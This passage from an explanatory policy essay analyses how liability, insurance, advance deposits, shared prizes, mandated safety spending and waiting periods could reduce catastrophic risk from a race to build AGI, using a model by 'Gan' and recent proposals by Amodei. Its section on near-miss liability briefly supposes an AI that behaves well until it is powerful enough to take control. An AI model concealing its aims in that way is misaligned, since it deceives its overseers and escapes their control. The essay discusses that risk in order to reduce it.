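Such losses would be hard to insure. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the second row requires cover of $3 trillion, far more than the $20 billion or so that commercial insurers could provide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. Its author has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge premiums for risks that private insurers can't cover. For a risk of extinction, these premiums would in effect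 be a tax on creating that risk, since nobody would be left to receive a payout.

### When liability has nothing to collect

Ordinary liability makes a company pay only after the harm has happened. It becomes less effective once the damage exceeds what the company can pay, and after human extinction there would be no courts to enforce it. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* extends this objection to insurance, bonds and capital requirements, which it says all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It argues that only licensing, independent testing and the power to stop a dangerous activity can prevent a catastrophe.

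The insurance paper replies that preventing smaller disasters should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two are related. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar argument, predicting that smaller disasters and extinction would both come from AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. This argument is weaker for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control, because such a system would cause no smaller disasters for courts to punish.

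Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should sometimes set damages for a smaller accident to reflect the much larger harm the company risked.

Suppose a certain failure happens once a year, and one in 1,000 of these failures becomes a $5 trillion disaster. Under ordinary liability, a company that could lose at most $400 billion would face an average cost of only $0.4 billion a year from such disasters. If a court added $5 billion to the damages for each near miss, the company's average cost would rise to about $5 billion a year.

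Near-miss liability works in this example because it charges the company while it can still pay. Timing plays no part in the improvement, because a disaster is as likely in the first year as in any other. Near-miss liability would also bring the cost forward if failures were minor at first and became catastrophic only as AI grew more capable.

But a company that expected to pay $5 billion for each near miss would have a strong reason to hide incidents like the 80 or more losses of control that California says OpenAI disclosed. The rule would need inspectors who could find incidents themselves. Courts would also need a credible estimate of how often such a failure becomes a disaster.

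A limited disaster may not slow a race unless the law changes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such a disaster would make developers think a catastrophe could be worse than they had assumed, but that this loss would still cancel out when they decided whether to go first. Developers who believed they were safer than their rivals might even speed up. The paper predicts that the disaster would help only if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize.

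### Deposits in advance and a shared prize

The same paper proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian before they deploy AGI. A developer would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. The penalty would therefore not depend on a court surviving a catastrophe. It would also fall only on the developer that deployed first, so it wouldn't cancel out as a shared loss does.

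In the earlier example with two developers, a safe AGI is worth $1 trillion, deployment costs $100 billion, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs each developer $10 trillion. Going first is worth $400 billion more than following. The paper proposes a general rule that private liability should be twice the loss to one developer, which is $20 trillion here. A developer would then deploy only when the expected benefit exceeded the expected harm to both. The paper acknowledges that no company or government could deposit that much, and suggests smaller deposits to discourage disasters that people could survive.

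However, a much smaller deposit would remove the advantage of going first in this example. Under the paper's formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the AI is unsafe, so $800 billion is enough, because a 50% chance of losing it cancels the $400 billion advantage. If the developer instead loses the deposit after any uncertified launch, as the paper describes it, $400 billion is enough.

At a discount rate of 10%, a fine due ten years after an unsafe launch would have to be about $2.1 trillion to have the same effect as the $800 billion deposit. The required deposit also depends on the prize. If a safe AGI were worth $3 trillion, the advantage of going first would be $1.4 trillion, and the deposit would have to grow to match. According to the paper, however, a developer might willingly give up even a large deposit in exchange for lasting dominance.

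Sharing the prize reduces the temptation directly. With the same figures, the loser must receive 49.5% of the value of a safe AGI under the paper's formula, which is again enough to make developers wait until the benefits exceed the expected harm to both. A 40% share would be enough to remove the advantage of going first in this example. The leader would expect $300 billion from its share and pay $100 billion to deploy, leaving it with the same $200 billion that the follower would expect. The result is the same at any discount rate and however late the catastrophe comes.

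Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Under the clause, developers promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Without it, two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of anyone's capability each choose a safety of 0.5. If the winner gives away half the prize, and both teams value a donated dollar at 60% of one they keep, the formulas in the two papers imply that safety rises to 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 20%. Each team's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.44, which gives both a reason to join.

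A company might still refuse to join unless its rivals do, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. A harder problem is that the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

Gan also finds that the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49% if the prize that goes only to the winner shrinks from half to a quarter of everything the labs stand to receive. Both results support the view that rivalry is a major cause of danger, since the harm comes no sooner in either case.

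### Requiring more safety work

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

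Gan estimates what such an agreement could achieve if it led every lab to spend more of its computing power on safety:

| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capability by racing labs | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The labs respond to the extra safety work by speeding up capability research. At a safety share of 25%, they put the remaining 75% into capability and leave nothing for customers. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46%, based on interpolation from Gan's other results. The faster capability research therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit of the extra safety work.

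The other limit is diminishing returns to computing power. In Gan's model, using five times as much of it on safety makes safety knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast. Audits might instead make existing safety work more productive. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the old speed, but to only 66% after the labs sped up.

More safety work helps even when every lab keeps racing, but most of the danger remains because each lab still gains by finishing first.

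### Rules that slow everyone down

Gan's common rule on capability research cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6%, but only by adding more than four years to the takeoff period. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best version gives a 47% chance of catastrophe, slightly better than requiring every lab to spend 25% on safety.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a more limited way to slow AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. His follow-up on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using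 it internally, undergo outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could block models that were too dangerous or lacked safeguards to match their abilities.

The remaining principle is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend this period. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, during which the company can still use the new model for safety and security research.

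Gan does not analyze this proposal, but the model allows a rough calculation. Suppose the takeoff period includes four generations of AI, every lab waits after each one, and a month of waiting improves safety as much as a month gained through slower research.

| Wait after each generation | Total delay | Approximate chance of catastrophe |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 75% |
| 14 days | 1.8 months | 71% |
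| 60 days | 8 months | 57% |
| 90 days | 12 months | 47% |

These figures are optimistic. Labs could win back up to 3.4 months by putting as much computing power as possible into capability between the waits. The chance in the last row would then be about 56%. Researchers could also continue capability work with older models during each wait, which would shorten the delay.

A waiting period doesn't require a court, an insurer or a company with enough money to pay for a catastrophe, and impatient developers have to wait as long as patient ones. However, people can learn only a limited amount in that time. Ninety days might be long enough to catch a model that misbehaves in its first tests, but not one whose harm takes years to appear.

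Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. In Gan's model, a six-week delay by one of three equal labs would cut that lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%. The industry's chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74% if the other two labs didn't change their plans.

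### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, responded to the September essay with a post telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for Washington (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). Sacks argued that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and that their demands for regulation might be an attempt at regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He also argued that they already had a commercial reason to be careful, because they would face large liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

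Gan's results answer part of this, because one lab that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Sacks could reply that two companies with a duopoly need only agree with each other. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Google says the latest ranks first on an index of coding agents.

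An agreement between competitors could also break antitrust law, which Sacks does not want to suspend. Gan notes that US guidance weighs the benefits and harms of joint standards case by case, and thinks the law can distinguish a limit on the pace of research from an agreement to fix prices.

Freedom Bunker also reports criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI but never addresses how to control the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also fears that leading companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

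Legislators can exempt smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by two House members in July 2026, would require only the largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by licensed outside organizations. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, according to amuseonx's commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Amuseonx still worries that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay companies so long that it worked like a ban.

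Some remedies are more likely than others to protect incumbents. Very few companies could set aside $400 billion, so a large deposit would favor the richest developers even if no official were biased. Premiums that rise with risk would cost a small, careful company less. Sacks also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei's November plan would keep existing liability, so a company that followed the new rules would still have to pay for damage caused by its carelessness.

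Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The same concern applies to a slowdown. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Four 90-day waits could use up that lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. Gan's calculations leave out foreign competitors, so they cannot show how much of the safety benefit would remain.

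Amodei's principles are still an outline for legislation. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Even the longer period would have applied only before release, so a company could have kept using the model to develop the next one.
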